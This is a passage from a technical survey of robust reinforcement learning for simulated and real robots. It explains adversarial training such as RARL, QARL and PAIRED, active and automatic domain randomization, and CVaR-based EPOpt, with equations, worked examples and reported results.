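RARL's best policy scored 7% higher on the half-cheetah, 8% higher on the walker, and about the same on the other tasks. Training against an adversary therefore did not reduce reward much in the undisturbed simulator, and sometimes increased it. But one lucky run in 50 can produce a high best-policy score, so the table does not show how well a typical run does. It also does not measure robustness, because the tests used the simulator's standard settings.

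RARL's advantage is clearer in the averages over all 50 runs. Its mean reward was higher on all four of the harder tasks, and its hopper runs varied much less. The two methods' best hopper policies were about equally good, so RARL helped on hopper by making more runs succeed.

Pinto and colleagues tested robustness in two ways. First, they froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it. The RARL policies performed better than policies trained without an adversary, which is not surprising, because the RARL policies had already faced similar adversaries. The second, more informative test took policies trained at the standard mass and friction and ran them at other values. For most combinations of mass and friction, the RARL policies earned clearly more reward on the hopper and the half-cheetah. The hopper test changed the mass of the torso, although the adversary had only pushed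 the foot during training.

### Action-robust MDPs

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) connects this kind of training to robust MDPs. Its adversary interferes with the agent's actions instead of applying forces to its body, and the paper defines two forms of interference.

In the probabilistic form, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with probability $\alpha$. If $\nu(b \mid s)$ is the probability that the adversary picks action $b$, the transition model becomes

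$$(1-\alpha)\,P(s' \mid s,a) + \alpha \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,b)$$

The rewards change in the same way. Tessler and colleagues show that these models form a convex, rectangular set, so this is a special case of a robust MDP. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the expected return after action $a$ in state $s$, including the adversary's later interference. The robust Bellman equation then simplifies to

$$v(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_b Q(s,b)$$

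The agent's choice does not affect the adversary's term, so the agent has no reason to randomize. This term lowers the value of states in which a single wrong action would greatly reduce the return. Suppose a robot can walk along a ledge, where the best action is worth 10 and the worst, stepping off, is worth 0. It can also take a detour, where the best action is worth 9.5 and the worst is worth 9. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the ledge is worth 9 and the detour 9.45, so the robust policy takes the detour, while an ordinary policy would take the ledge.

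In the noisy form, the robot executes the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$ of the two players' actions. The effect of the adversary's action depends on the agent's action, which the adversary doesn't know when it chooses. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may therefore have to be stochastic. They compare the probabilistic form to a sudden push and the noisy form to a steady force, such as the effect of a wrong mass. The noisy form is closer to RARL, where the adversary's force is added to the forces from the motors.

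For the probabilistic form, they also prove that an alternating procedure converges to the equilibrium. Each round computes the agent's best policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the actions that look worst for the agent. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is 0.9 if the adversary moves all the way and 0.99 if it moves a tenth of the way.

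The proof assumes finitely many states and exact calculations, so the procedure is only a heuristic with neural networks. In the noisy form, each round would also require solving a small game instead of an ordinary one-player problem.

Tessler and colleagues tuned both forms on the hopper, then tested them on other MuJoCo tasks with changed masses and random disturbances. On most tasks, both forms beat ordinary training, even without disturbances. But on the inverted pendulum, the probabilistic form did worse than ordinary training, possibly because its adversary was too strong for the task.

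One experiment by Tessler and colleagues suggests that part of the benefit depends little on exposure to disturbances. In the noisy form, most of the improvement remained when the agent collected its data without interference and the adversary affected only the learning updates. They interpret action robustness as a kind of regularization, a constraint that keeps a network from overfitting. In the probabilistic form, however, the agent benefited only if it experienced the interference during training.

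### Changes of physics that a bounded force cannot reproduce

How well a force can imitate an error in mass follows from Newton's second law. Suppose the simulator gives a body the mass $m$, but its true mass is $m + \Delta m$. The real body moves as the simulated one would if an extra force acted on it:

$$f = \Delta m\,(g - a)$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $a$ is the body's own acceleration. For an extra kilogram, this force is about 10 newtons downwards when the robot stands still and zero when it is in free fall. When the robot lands and decelerates at $3g$, it is about 39 newtons. An adversary with a limit of 20 newtons could imitate the extra kilogram while the robot stands, but not while it lands. The force also has to act on the part of the body whose mass is wrong, so an adversary that pushes only the foot cannot exactly reproduce a heavier torso.

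The restriction is tighter when the adversary acts through the robot's motors. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), Vinitsky, Du and colleagues let the adversary change each motor command by up to 0.25 in either direction, while the agent's own commands range from −1 to 1. They point out that such an adversary cannot represent large changes in mass or friction.

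Even a perfect equilibrium policy has no guarantee for such changes. It may still do well, as the RARL policies did at other masses, but only experiments can show whether it does. A force adversary's uncertainty set thus leaves out some constant errors in mass but includes pushes that no constant error could cause.

### Why alternating training can fail

Zero-sum games with finitely many states and actions always have an equilibrium. Tessler and colleagues cite an extension of this result to continuous actions, under suitable conditions. These theorems cover policies that can randomize freely. When the policies are neural networks, the set they can express may not contain an equilibrium. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), notes that it can then matter which player commits first.

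Alternating training can also miss an equilibrium that does exist. In the earlier two-by-two game, the adversary decides which of two actions gives a reward of 1. When the protagonist plays $a_1$, the adversary rewards $a_2$. The protagonist then switches to $a_2$, the adversary rewards $a_1$, and the cycle repeats forever, so neither player learns to mix its two options evenly. After each of its turns, the protagonist appears to have solved the game because it gets 1 against the current adversary, but its reward drops to 0 as soon as the adversary replies.

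Training can break down in smooth problems too. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (Reddi, Tölle and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2020 analysis by Zhang, Hu and Başar, which found that RARL can be unstable even in linear-quadratic problems, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and the players' actions, and the cost is quadratic. Without an adversary, these are among the easiest problems in control theory.

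A one-dimensional example shows one way this can happen. Let $x$ be a robot's distance from its target. At each step, $x$ becomes $kx + d$, where the protagonist's policy sets $k$ and the adversary adds a push $d$. The protagonist receives a penalty of $x^2$ per step, and the adversary receives a reward of $x^2 - 5d^2$, where the second term penalizes pushing. Under a constant push, $x$ settles at $d/(1-k)$.

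At $k = 0.5$, the adversary gains $4d^2$ per step from a constant push and loses $5d^2$, so the push is not worthwhile. At $k = 0.6$, it gains $6.25d^2$ and still loses $5d^2$, so a harder push is always better. A small update from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore leaves the adversary with no best reply, even though both values of $k$ bring an undisturbed robot back to its target. RARL's hard limit on forces rules out infinitely strong pushes, but it does not ensure that the two policies converge.

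Problems of this kind also appeared in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2019), which trained a simulated car to keep or change lanes on an empty three-lane road. The adversary could disturb the car's acceleration and steering by up to 20% of their maximum values. The paper tried RARL and a related method in which each player trains against the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

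Training in the zero-sum game produced three kinds of failure. Some policies became so cautious that they drove poorly. In other runs, the protagonist failed early in training and never recovered. The adversary also tended to apply the largest disturbance all the time, so the protagonist overfitted to this predictable disturbance and handled others badly.

### Training against several adversaries

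Vinitsky and colleagues explain such overfitting with the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary produces wind from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. When the wind stops, it keeps leaning and may fall over. Adding random noise to the adversary's actions hardly helps, because the noise averages out over time. The robot needs to prepare for a strong, persistent wind that could come from either side.

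One method trains several adversaries, each starting from different random weights. For each episode, it picks one at random to act throughout, and each adversary learns only from the episodes it acts in. If the protagonist learns to counteract one adversary, another can exploit the way the protagonist compensates.

To check for overfitting, Vinitsky and colleagues tested protagonists against adversaries from other training runs. Protagonists trained with a single adversary did well against their own but very badly against those from other runs. Protagonists trained with three adversaries did well against both their own and those from other runs.

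The table gives the mean reward over ten training runs on held-out tests of transfer to different physics, which changed the friction of individual body parts. The ant is a four-legged robot. The domain randomization baseline trained on random values of overall friction and torso mass.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
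| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

The gain from training against several adversaries is large on the hopper, moderate on the half-cheetah and negligible on the ant. In another set of hopper tests, which scaled the overall friction and the torso mass, a policy trained against one adversary scored 1,094, slightly below the 1,182 of ordinary training, while a policy trained against three scored 2,039. Pinto and colleagues had found a clear benefit from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the original adversary applied its forces at hand-picked places.

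Domain randomization did best on two of the three robots but scored far below ordinary training on the half-cheetah. There, friction varied from 0.1 to 0.9 times its normal value, and the policy learned to do well at low friction at the expense of higher friction. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the range to between 0.5 and 1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method on that robot. Domain randomization therefore beats the adversaries when its range is well chosen, but training with an adversary requires less knowledge of which range to choose.

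On the hopper, results improved with up to three adversaries and then roughly declined, perhaps because each adversary gets less training when the total number of simulated steps is fixed. Vinitsky and colleagues do not have a theoretical explanation for why populations of adversaries help. A population may approximate the mixed strategies that an equilibrium can require, or it may just make it more likely that at least one adversary is strong.

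### Keeping the task solvable

Several remedies instead change the adversary's objective so that it does not make the task impossible. Ma and colleagues gave the adversary a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance. Early in training, when even a weak disturbance upsets the car, the adversary can collect the bonus by disturbing it gently, and it has to use more force only as the protagonist improves. They report that this led to more efficient driving and fewer collisions than ordinary reinforcement learning.

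Huang and colleagues changed both the adversary's objective and the protagonist's updates. Their adversary maximizes

$$w\,\big(-U_\psi(\pi)\big) + (1-w)\max_{\pi'} U_\psi(\pi')$$

where $\psi$ stands for the adversary's policy, which determines the environment. A third agent, trained in the same environment, estimates the highest achievable return. At $w = 1$, this is RARL's objective. At $w = 1/2$, it is half the protagonist's regret, so the adversary gains nothing from an environment in which no policy can succeed.

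Huang and colleagues treat training as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader (the protagonist) commits to a strategy and a follower (the adversary) then responds. An ordinary update improves the protagonist against the adversary's current policy. Their update adds a term that estimates how the adversary would change its policy in response. This term requires second derivatives, so the computation grows with the square of the number of network weights.

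One test of the method simulated a car merging onto a highway, with the adversary controlling how aggressively another car accelerated. Within about 20 rounds, the zero-sum adversary learned to block the lane before the merging car could enter it. The protagonist then learned nothing useful and drove to the end of the ramp. With $w = 1/2$, the protagonist learned to merge and move directly to the far lane, out of the other car's way.

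In a second task, a spacecraft had to land with engines that responded late. Policies trained with $w$ at 0.4 or 0.5 were robust, those trained at 0.6 or 1 were too cautious, and those trained at 0 were not robust. With $w$ fixed at 0.5, the Stackelberg updates also made training more stable than two standard update rules did. Both changes seem to help, but Huang and colleagues tested them on only these two tasks, with five training runs per method.

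Reddi and colleagues start with an adversary that acts at random and gradually make it more competent. Their method, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), controls the adversary's competence with a temperature $\tau$. The adversary aims to choose each action with a probability proportional to $\exp(-J/\tau)$, where $J$ is the protagonist's expected return after that action. At a high temperature, all actions are about equally likely. As the temperature approaches zero, the adversary almost always picks the most damaging one. QARL lowers the temperature step by step, but only while the protagonist's return stays above a chosen threshold.

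The experiments compared QARL with several alternatives on 15 MuJoCo tasks. The table gives average changes relative to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm, trained here without an adversary. Performance is the return against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy. Robustness is the return without an adversary when properties such as mass and friction change.

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
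|---|---|---|
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| RARL with random noise in the updates | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| Force rises on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Force rises as the protagonist improves | −14.7% | −3.3% |
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |

Gradually raising the adversary's force worked much less well than gradually raising its competence. In a separate maze task, a four-legged robot had to reach a goal while the adversary blew wind at it. The RARL policy failed, but the QARL policy learned to anchor one leg to the ground and withstood winds four times as strong as those in training.

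QARL had less of an advantage in a later comparison. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with their own, RACER, on four tasks. RACER penalizes the adversary when the robot is already in a risky state, for example when its torso is too low. This discourages the adversary from repeatedly knocking over a robot that is about to fall anyway, which would teach the protagonist little. RACER also penalizes disagreement between the two networks that estimate the protagonist's future return, because attacks tend to make their estimates diverge.

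The table gives the return against a newly trained adversary, with standard deviations over five training runs.

| Task | RARL | QARL | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 |
| Hopper, standing | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 |
| Half-cheetah, running | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 |
| Cartpole, balancing | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 |

QARL scored below RARL on two of the four tasks. RACER had the highest mean on all four, but each lead is smaller than RACER's standard deviation, so five runs are too few to show that it is better. Somewhat more direct evidence for its central idea comes from the running walker, where Wu and colleagues compared adversaries that attacked less in risky states, attacked more in them, or ignored risk. Attacking less gave substantially higher returns and less variation between runs, while attacking more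 destabilized training.

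## Active domain randomization: learning which simulator settings to train on

RARL's adversaries apply forces to the robot, so they cannot exactly reproduce a constant error such as a wrong mass. Active domain randomization chooses the simulator settings instead. As in ordinary domain randomization, the designer sets a range for every parameter, and each setting stays fixed for an episode. The method then learns which settings within those ranges to sample more often.

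In *Active Domain Randomization*, Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019) motivate the method with a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly in a marked zone. They varied the strength of its main engine from 8 to 20, with a default of 13. A policy trained only at 13 landed successfully at every strength above 12, so under uniform sampling of the range, two-thirds of the training episodes use strengths that need no special training. A policy trained only on strengths from 8 to 11 did better over the whole range than one trained on all of it.

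A designer can pick the hard settings by hand when there is one parameter and its effect is obvious, but usually can't tell which combinations are hard when eight parameters interact. Khirodkar, Yoo and Kitani (2018), in *VADRA*, found a similar problem in computer vision, where uniform sampling of rendering parameters wastes computation on easy images.

### How the sampler learns

The method trains three kinds of neural network together: the policy, a group of small networks called particles that propose settings, and a discriminator that compares the policy's behaviour in different environments. Each round has four steps:

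1. Each particle takes a setting as input and outputs a change to it. If every parameter's range runs from 0 to 1, the change is at most 0.05.
2. The policy runs in each proposed environment, and also in a reference environment with the simulator's default settings.
3. For each transition (a state, an action and the next state), the discriminator estimates the probability that it came from a proposed environment. These estimates determine the particle's reward.
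4. The policy learns from the episodes in the proposed environments, using the ordinary task reward. The particles learn from their own rewards, and the discriminator learns from both sets of episodes.

If $\tau_i$ is the policy's trajectory in the environment that particle $i$ proposed, the particle's reward is

$$r_i = \log D(\text{proposed} \mid \tau_i)$$

The reward is highest, at $\log 1 = 0$, when the discriminator is certain that the trajectory came from a proposed environment. If the discriminator can only guess, the reward is $\log 0.5$, or about −0.69. The idea is that a policy behaves unusually where it struggles. As the policy improves in a proposed environment, its behaviour there becomes more like its behaviour in the reference environment, the reward falls, and the particles move elsewhere.

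Particles that only chased this reward could all end up in the same place. Mehta and colleagues therefore use Stein variational policy gradient, which also pushes the particles apart. If $\phi_i$ stands for the weights of particle $i$, the update is

$$\phi_i \leftarrow \phi_i + \frac{\epsilon}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\,\nabla_{\phi_j}J(\phi_j) + \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_j}k(\phi_j,\phi_i)\Big]$$

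Here $N$ is the number of particles, $\epsilon$ is the step size and $J(\phi_j)$ is the expected reward of particle $j$. The kernel $k$ measures how similar two particles are. It is 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. The first term moves each particle towards higher reward, using the experience of similar particles as well as its own. The second term pushes similar particles apart, with a strength set by the temperature $\alpha$.

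To see the repulsion, suppose there are two particles, each with a single weight, that the weights are 0 and 1, and that $k = \exp(-(\phi_j-\phi_i)^2)$. For the particle with weight 0, the gradient of the kernel with respect to the other weight is about −0.74, so the second term pushes that particle's weight below 0, away from 1. By symmetry, it pushes the other particle's weight above 1.

The repulsion acts on the particles' weights, but two networks with different weights can still propose the same setting. To add variety, the procedure also moves each particle to a random setting every 50 steps.

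### What the discriminator's score measures

Let $p_{\text{prop}}(x)$ and $p_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the frequencies of a transition $x$ in the proposed and the reference environments. With equal amounts of data from both, an ideal discriminator outputs

$$D(x) = \frac{p_{\text{prop}}(x)}{p_{\text{prop}}(x) + p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

This formula doesn't include the policy's return or the best achievable return, so the sampler optimizes neither maximin return nor minimax regret, although it can choose some of the same simulator settings as methods that do.

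Suppose a policy lands the spacecraft perfectly at engine strengths 13 and 20. The same burst of thrust slows the craft more at strength 20, so the discriminator can recognize transitions from that setting and give a reward close to the maximum. Yet the policy's return is as high as it can be and its regret is zero, so an adversary that minimized return or maximized regret would have no incentive to choose strength 20.

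The reward can also be low when regret is high. If a door in a maze is open in the proposed environment and closed in the reference one, but the policy never goes near it, the trajectories are identical and the reward is low. The policy's regret is still high if the door leads to a much shorter route.

Active domain randomization can concentrate training on settings that are too hard to learn from. Mehta and colleagues first let the lander's engine strength vary from 6 to 20. Below about 8, the task was almost impossible because the lander always hit the ground too fast. The particles concentrated on these weak engines, and the resulting policies were poor. An adversary rewarded for low return would also favor these settings, while one rewarded for regret would gain almost nothing from them.

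Raising the lower limit to 8 solved the problem. Mehta and colleagues count the episode as a benefit, because the lopsided sampling exposed a bad range before any test on a real robot. A person still had to notice the pattern and change the range.

### Results in simulation and on robot arms

The experiments used the lander and two kinds of robot arm. One arm must push a puck to a target, and the other must touch a goal with its tip. The table gives the training ranges and the harder settings used for testing. Values are multiples of the default, except for engine strength.

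| Task | Varied parameters | Training | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | Engine strength | 8 to 20 | 8 to 11 |
| Pushing | Puck friction and damping | 0.67 to 1.0 | 0.5 to 0.67 |
| Reaching | Damping of four joints | 0.3 to 2.0 | 0.2 |
| | Maximum torque of four joints | 1.0 to 4.0 | 1.0 |

On the lander, active domain randomization did almost as well as training on the hand-picked range, while uniform sampling failed at low engine strengths. Active domain randomization sampled engine strengths roughly uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then favoured strong engines until about 800,000 steps. By then the policy could handle strong engines, and the sampler shifted to weak ones. In this task, the discriminator's score did fall as the policy improved.

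The pushing and reaching tests went beyond the training ranges. In the pushing task, the puck kept sliding after contact in only a quarter of the training environments, and this sliding is what makes the task hard. The learned sampler selected those environments more often, and its policies beat uniformly trained ones in all but one of the test regions outside the training range. The uniformly trained policies lost skills on the hard setting that they had acquired earlier in training. In the reaching task, the held-out arm was so weak that it could sag into positions it could not lift itself out of. Active domain randomization again did better, with less variation between runs.

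In the real-robot tests, Mehta and colleagues ran each of five policies per method on 25 random goals, without further training. They varied the motor torque for the reaching arm and the puck's friction for the pushing arm. Active domain randomization performed as well as or better than uniform sampling in each condition, and more consistently. Each method had 125 trials per condition, but these came from only five independent training runs.

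The comparison also favours the learned sampler because training stopped after a million steps in the proposed environments, not counting the reference runs. If episodes were of similar length, the method simulated about twice as many steps as uniform sampling.

A trained sampler can be reused. Mehta and colleagues kept the lander's particles and discriminator and used them to train a new policy from scratch. The new policy generalized even better than the first, although it learned the default setting more slowly. They argue that a trained RARL adversary would instead overpower a new policy.

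### Self-play and meta-learning versions

Raparthy, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization*, replaced the discriminator's score with a difference in completion times. One agent, Alice, moves the robot to some position in the reference environment and then stops. A second agent, Bob, has to reach the same position in a randomized environment. If they take $t_a$ and $t_b$ steps, Alice and the particles receive

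$$r = v\,\max(0,\; t_b - t_a)$$

where $v$ is a scaling factor. This is closer to regret because it compares two performances on the same goal. But Alice acts in the reference environment, so her time does not show what was achievable in Bob's.

The formula also gives a high reward when Bob's task is impossible. The experiments used $v = 0.2$ and a limit of 100 steps. With these values, the reward is 2 if Alice takes 20 steps to reach a goal and Bob takes 30, but 16 if Bob runs out of time. Raparthy and colleagues expected this not to matter much, because Alice's acting policy is a delayed copy of Bob's and her goals should stay near his abilities. When they included physically unstable friction values in the range, the sampler avoided them, but the formula does not guarantee this.

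In hard simulated environments, the method beat both uniform sampling and self-play without randomization on the reaching and pushing arms. It beat both baselines again on the real pushing arm, and roughly matched or beat self-play on the real reaching arm. The original active domain randomization did better on the real pushing arm, but under different conditions, because the researchers could not return to their laboratory to repeat the earlier tests.

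In *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020) applied the sampler to policies that adapt to each new task with one gradient step. Their discriminator compares the policy's behaviour before and after that step, so the method needs no reference environment or extra runs.

The learned sampler helped most clearly in a simple navigation task, where a point has to move to a goal. With uniform sampling, all five training runs converged when each goal coordinate lay within 0.5 of the start, but only two converged when that limit was 1, and one when it was 2. The learned sampler made training more stable and improved results both inside and outside the training range. For a simulated four-legged robot, it made little or no difference. It also did not stop some policies from getting worse when they adapted. In several tasks, changing the training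 range affected results more than changing how the method sampled within it.

### EPOpt and conditional value at risk

Rajeswaran and colleagues' *EPOpt* leaves the sampling distribution alone and changes which episodes the policy learns from. For a worst fraction $\epsilon$ of environments, its objective, the conditional value at risk, is

$$\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[U_\theta(\pi) \;\big|\; U_\theta(\pi) \le y_\epsilon(\pi)\big]$$

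Here $y_\epsilon(\pi)$ is the return that the policy falls below in a fraction $\epsilon$ of environments. The objective is the average return at $\epsilon = 1$ and approaches the worst-case return as $\epsilon$ approaches zero.

Suppose one policy returns 10 in nine of ten equally likely environments and 0 in the tenth, while another returns 6 in all of them. The first policy has the higher average return, 9 against 6, but its worst-case return is 0 rather than 6. For any $\epsilon$ of at least 0.1, the first policy's conditional value at risk is $10 - 1/\epsilon$. This equals the second policy's value of 6 at $\epsilon = 0.25$, so the preference switches there.

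In each round of training, Rajeswaran and colleagues drew 240 environments and ran one episode in each. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the policy learned only from the 24 episodes with the lowest returns. This only approximates the objective, because an unlucky start can produce a low return even in an easy environment. Using a small $\epsilon$ from the beginning made training unstable because the policy had too few successes to learn from, so they used every episode for the first half of training.

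The choice of $\epsilon$ had a large effect on the hopper's results:

| $\epsilon$ | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |
| 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| 0.2 | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| 0.5 | 3,122 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| 1.0 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |

Reducing $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 greatly improved the 10th percentile and only slightly lowered the mean. Reducing it again to 0.05 lowered both and barely raised the 5th percentile. So a stricter objective can give a worse policy even in fairly bad environments, perhaps because each update uses only 12 episodes.

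Unsolvable environments are a problem here too, because the objective uses return. If a tenth of the environments are impossible and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the policy may learn almost entirely from unavoidable failures. Unlike a learned adversary, though, *EPOpt* cannot make these environments more common in the sample.

*EPOpt* can also correct the distribution with data from the target environment. After each episode there, it uses Bayes' rule to give more weight to parameter values that explain the observed movements. In one test, the target hopper's mass and friction were far from the values the initial distribution favoured, but five target episodes were enough to find a policy that kept the hopper moving without falling. The target was also a simulation, so this did not test adaptation to a real robot.

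### OpenAI's automatic domain randomization

Automatic domain randomization is a different method from Mehta and colleagues' active domain randomization, though both are abbreviated ADR. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) start with a single environment based on measurements of the real robot and widen each parameter's range as the policy improves.

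To test a range, the algorithm fixes one parameter at its upper or lower limit and draws the others uniformly from their current ranges. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them and moves the limit outwards if average performance is above a high threshold, or inwards if it is below a low threshold. The algorithm still draws training environments uniformly from the current ranges.

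Mehta and colleagues' sampler searches for settings where behaviour is unusual, whereas this algorithm adds harder settings only after the policy handles the current limits. A range therefore tends to stop growing when it reaches an impossible value. Because the test fixes only one parameter at a time, it can miss failures that occur only when several are extreme at once.

Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on turning a block in a robot hand. The score is the number of target orientations reached in a row, up to 50. The table compares policies trained with hand-set ranges to policies trained with automatic randomization, tested in 500 simulated trials and 10 trials on the real hand.

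| Training | Simulation, mean | Real hand, mean | Real hand, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, 13.8 days | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longest run | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

The two 13.8-day runs used the same network, computing power and training settings, so the difference between 2.7 and 13.3 is good evidence for the method. The hand-set ranges came from an earlier version of the robot and simulator, and nobody had retuned them. The simulated scores hardly differed, which shows that a good score in simulation can be a poor predictor of transfer.

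On the harder Rubik's cube task, the matched runs averaged 3.8 successful moves with automatic ranges and 1.8 with hand-set ones. A policy trained for months at a larger scale averaged 26.8 moves when sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces. In 2 of 10 trials, it completed a full 43-move sequence, equivalent to solving a scrambled cube. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never completed the sequence. This policy also had more computation and several design changes, so its advantage over the matched runs does not come only from wider ranges.

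Growing the ranges gradually also helped. In simulation, policies trained on fixed ranges learned more slowly than one trained on growing ranges, and wider fixed ranges slowed learning further.

There is evidence that the policy used its memory to infer the hidden parameters. In simulated trials, each turn of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds less after some practice than at the start. When Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory partway through, the turns became slower and then sped up again. A separate network could predict from the memory's contents, with over 80% accuracy, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

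### Which guarantees exist

Mehta and colleagues do not prove that their particles, policy and discriminator converge, or that the final policy is robust. Their method has no zero-sum game, which removes one known source of instability, but its three kinds of network still learn from one another's changing output. Akkaya and colleagues also support automatic domain randomization with experiments rather than a proof.

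Conditional value at risk gives a simple guarantee for a finished policy. If a policy's conditional value at risk at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 2,000, it has at least a 90% chance of a return of 2,000 or more in an environment drawn from the training distribution, because the average of the worst tenth of returns cannot exceed the return that separates them from the rest. However, the real robot need not resemble a random draw from that distribution, and training may not find the policy with the highest conditional value at risk.

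Chen and Hu's bounds concern ordinary domain randomization. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that all the bounds its authors know of for transfer with domain randomization require, at a minimum, that the number of actions be finite. Joint torques are usually continuous, so these bounds do not directly cover the robot arms or the hopper.

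### Learned randomization since 2025

Hand-set ranges remain common, although *Point Bridge* (2026) observes that finding effective ones often takes careful tuning and considerable human effort. Making the ranges as wide as possible instead is risky. *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?* (2025) cites experiments in which varying the camera's position helped transfer but varying it too much hindered it.

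*Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) still uses a fixed distribution because it is quick and fairly easy to set up, but acknowledges that adaptive methods tend to produce better policies. It describes the most advanced adaptive methods as using real-world data to guide the simulator. Mehta and colleagues' method does not need real-world data.

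Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, learn a distribution over simulator settings with a normalizing flow, a neural network that can represent complicated probability distributions. Unlike an adversary, their sampler is trained to favour settings where the policy earns a high reward. A second term in the training objective keeps the distribution broad, since otherwise it could narrow to the easiest environments. They report greater robustness than methods that learn simpler distributions, in tests on six simulated domains and one real one.

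## Environment generators rewarded with regret

Active domain randomization favours settings in which the policy behaves unusually, and RARL's adversary favours forces that lower the policy's return. Neither signal shows whether another policy could have done better under the same conditions. Dennis and colleagues built PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) to make that comparison. A second agent, the antagonist, acts in the same environments as the protagonist, and the generator earns a reward when the antagonist does better.

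### Underspecified environments

PAIRED starts from an underspecified environment, a simulator with some parameters left open. Its transition model takes those parameters as an extra input:

$$P(s' \mid s, a, \theta_t)$$

A complete setting is a sequence $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T)$. If the setting describes the walls of a maze, all the entries are the same, whereas if it describes an adversary pushing a robot, each entry holds the forces for one time step. This definition therefore covers both maze builders and force adversaries.

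In the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues, the generator works on a grid with 169 free squares. It places the agent, then the goal, and then up to 50 walls, one at a time. Its input is the whole grid and random numbers that let it vary its designs. The agents observe only a 5-by-5 patch of the grid and have to remember the rest.

RARL fits less closely because its adversary sees the robot's state and reacts to it, so two protagonists would receive different forces from the same adversary. In PAIRED's hopper experiments, the adversary sees only the time step, and both agents receive the same schedule of joint torques. RARL's adversary learned to wait until the hopper's foot leaves the ground, which PAIRED's adversary can't do.

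### From a decision rule to a distribution over environments

Dennis and colleagues prove that nearly any ranking of policies is a ranking by expected return under some policy-dependent choice of environments. This is because each policy can have its own distribution over environments, which can give it any expected return between its lowest and highest returns.

Suppose policy A returns 2 in one environment and 8 in another, while policy B returns 5 in both and so scores 5 however often it faces each. If A faces the second environment three times out of four, it scores 6.5 and ranks first. If A faces the first environment three times out of four, it scores 3.5 and B ranks first. No choice of frequencies could rank A first if A's best return were below B's worst, but then B would totally dominate A and no sensible rule would rank A first.

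The theorem applies to nearly every ranking of policies, so it gives no reason to prefer regret over other criteria. It does show that choosing a decision rule and choosing how to generate environments are the same problem. Under the mixture of environments that represents minimax regret, the expected return of each policy that isn't dominated is a constant minus a multiple of its worst-case regret. Computing that mixture requires finding the highest-regret environment for every policy, but PAIRED only searches for high-regret environments for the protagonist's current policy.

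### One round of PAIRED

PAIRED trains three neural networks together, all from random starting weights. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator proposes an environment $\theta$.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each run several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm subtracts the protagonist's average return from the antagonist's best return to estimate the protagonist's regret.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates all three networks. The generator and the antagonist receive the estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative.

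If $G^A_i$ and $G^P_i$ are the returns of the two agents in their $i$-th episode, and each runs $n$ episodes, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{Regret}}_\theta = \max_i G^A_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G^P_i$$

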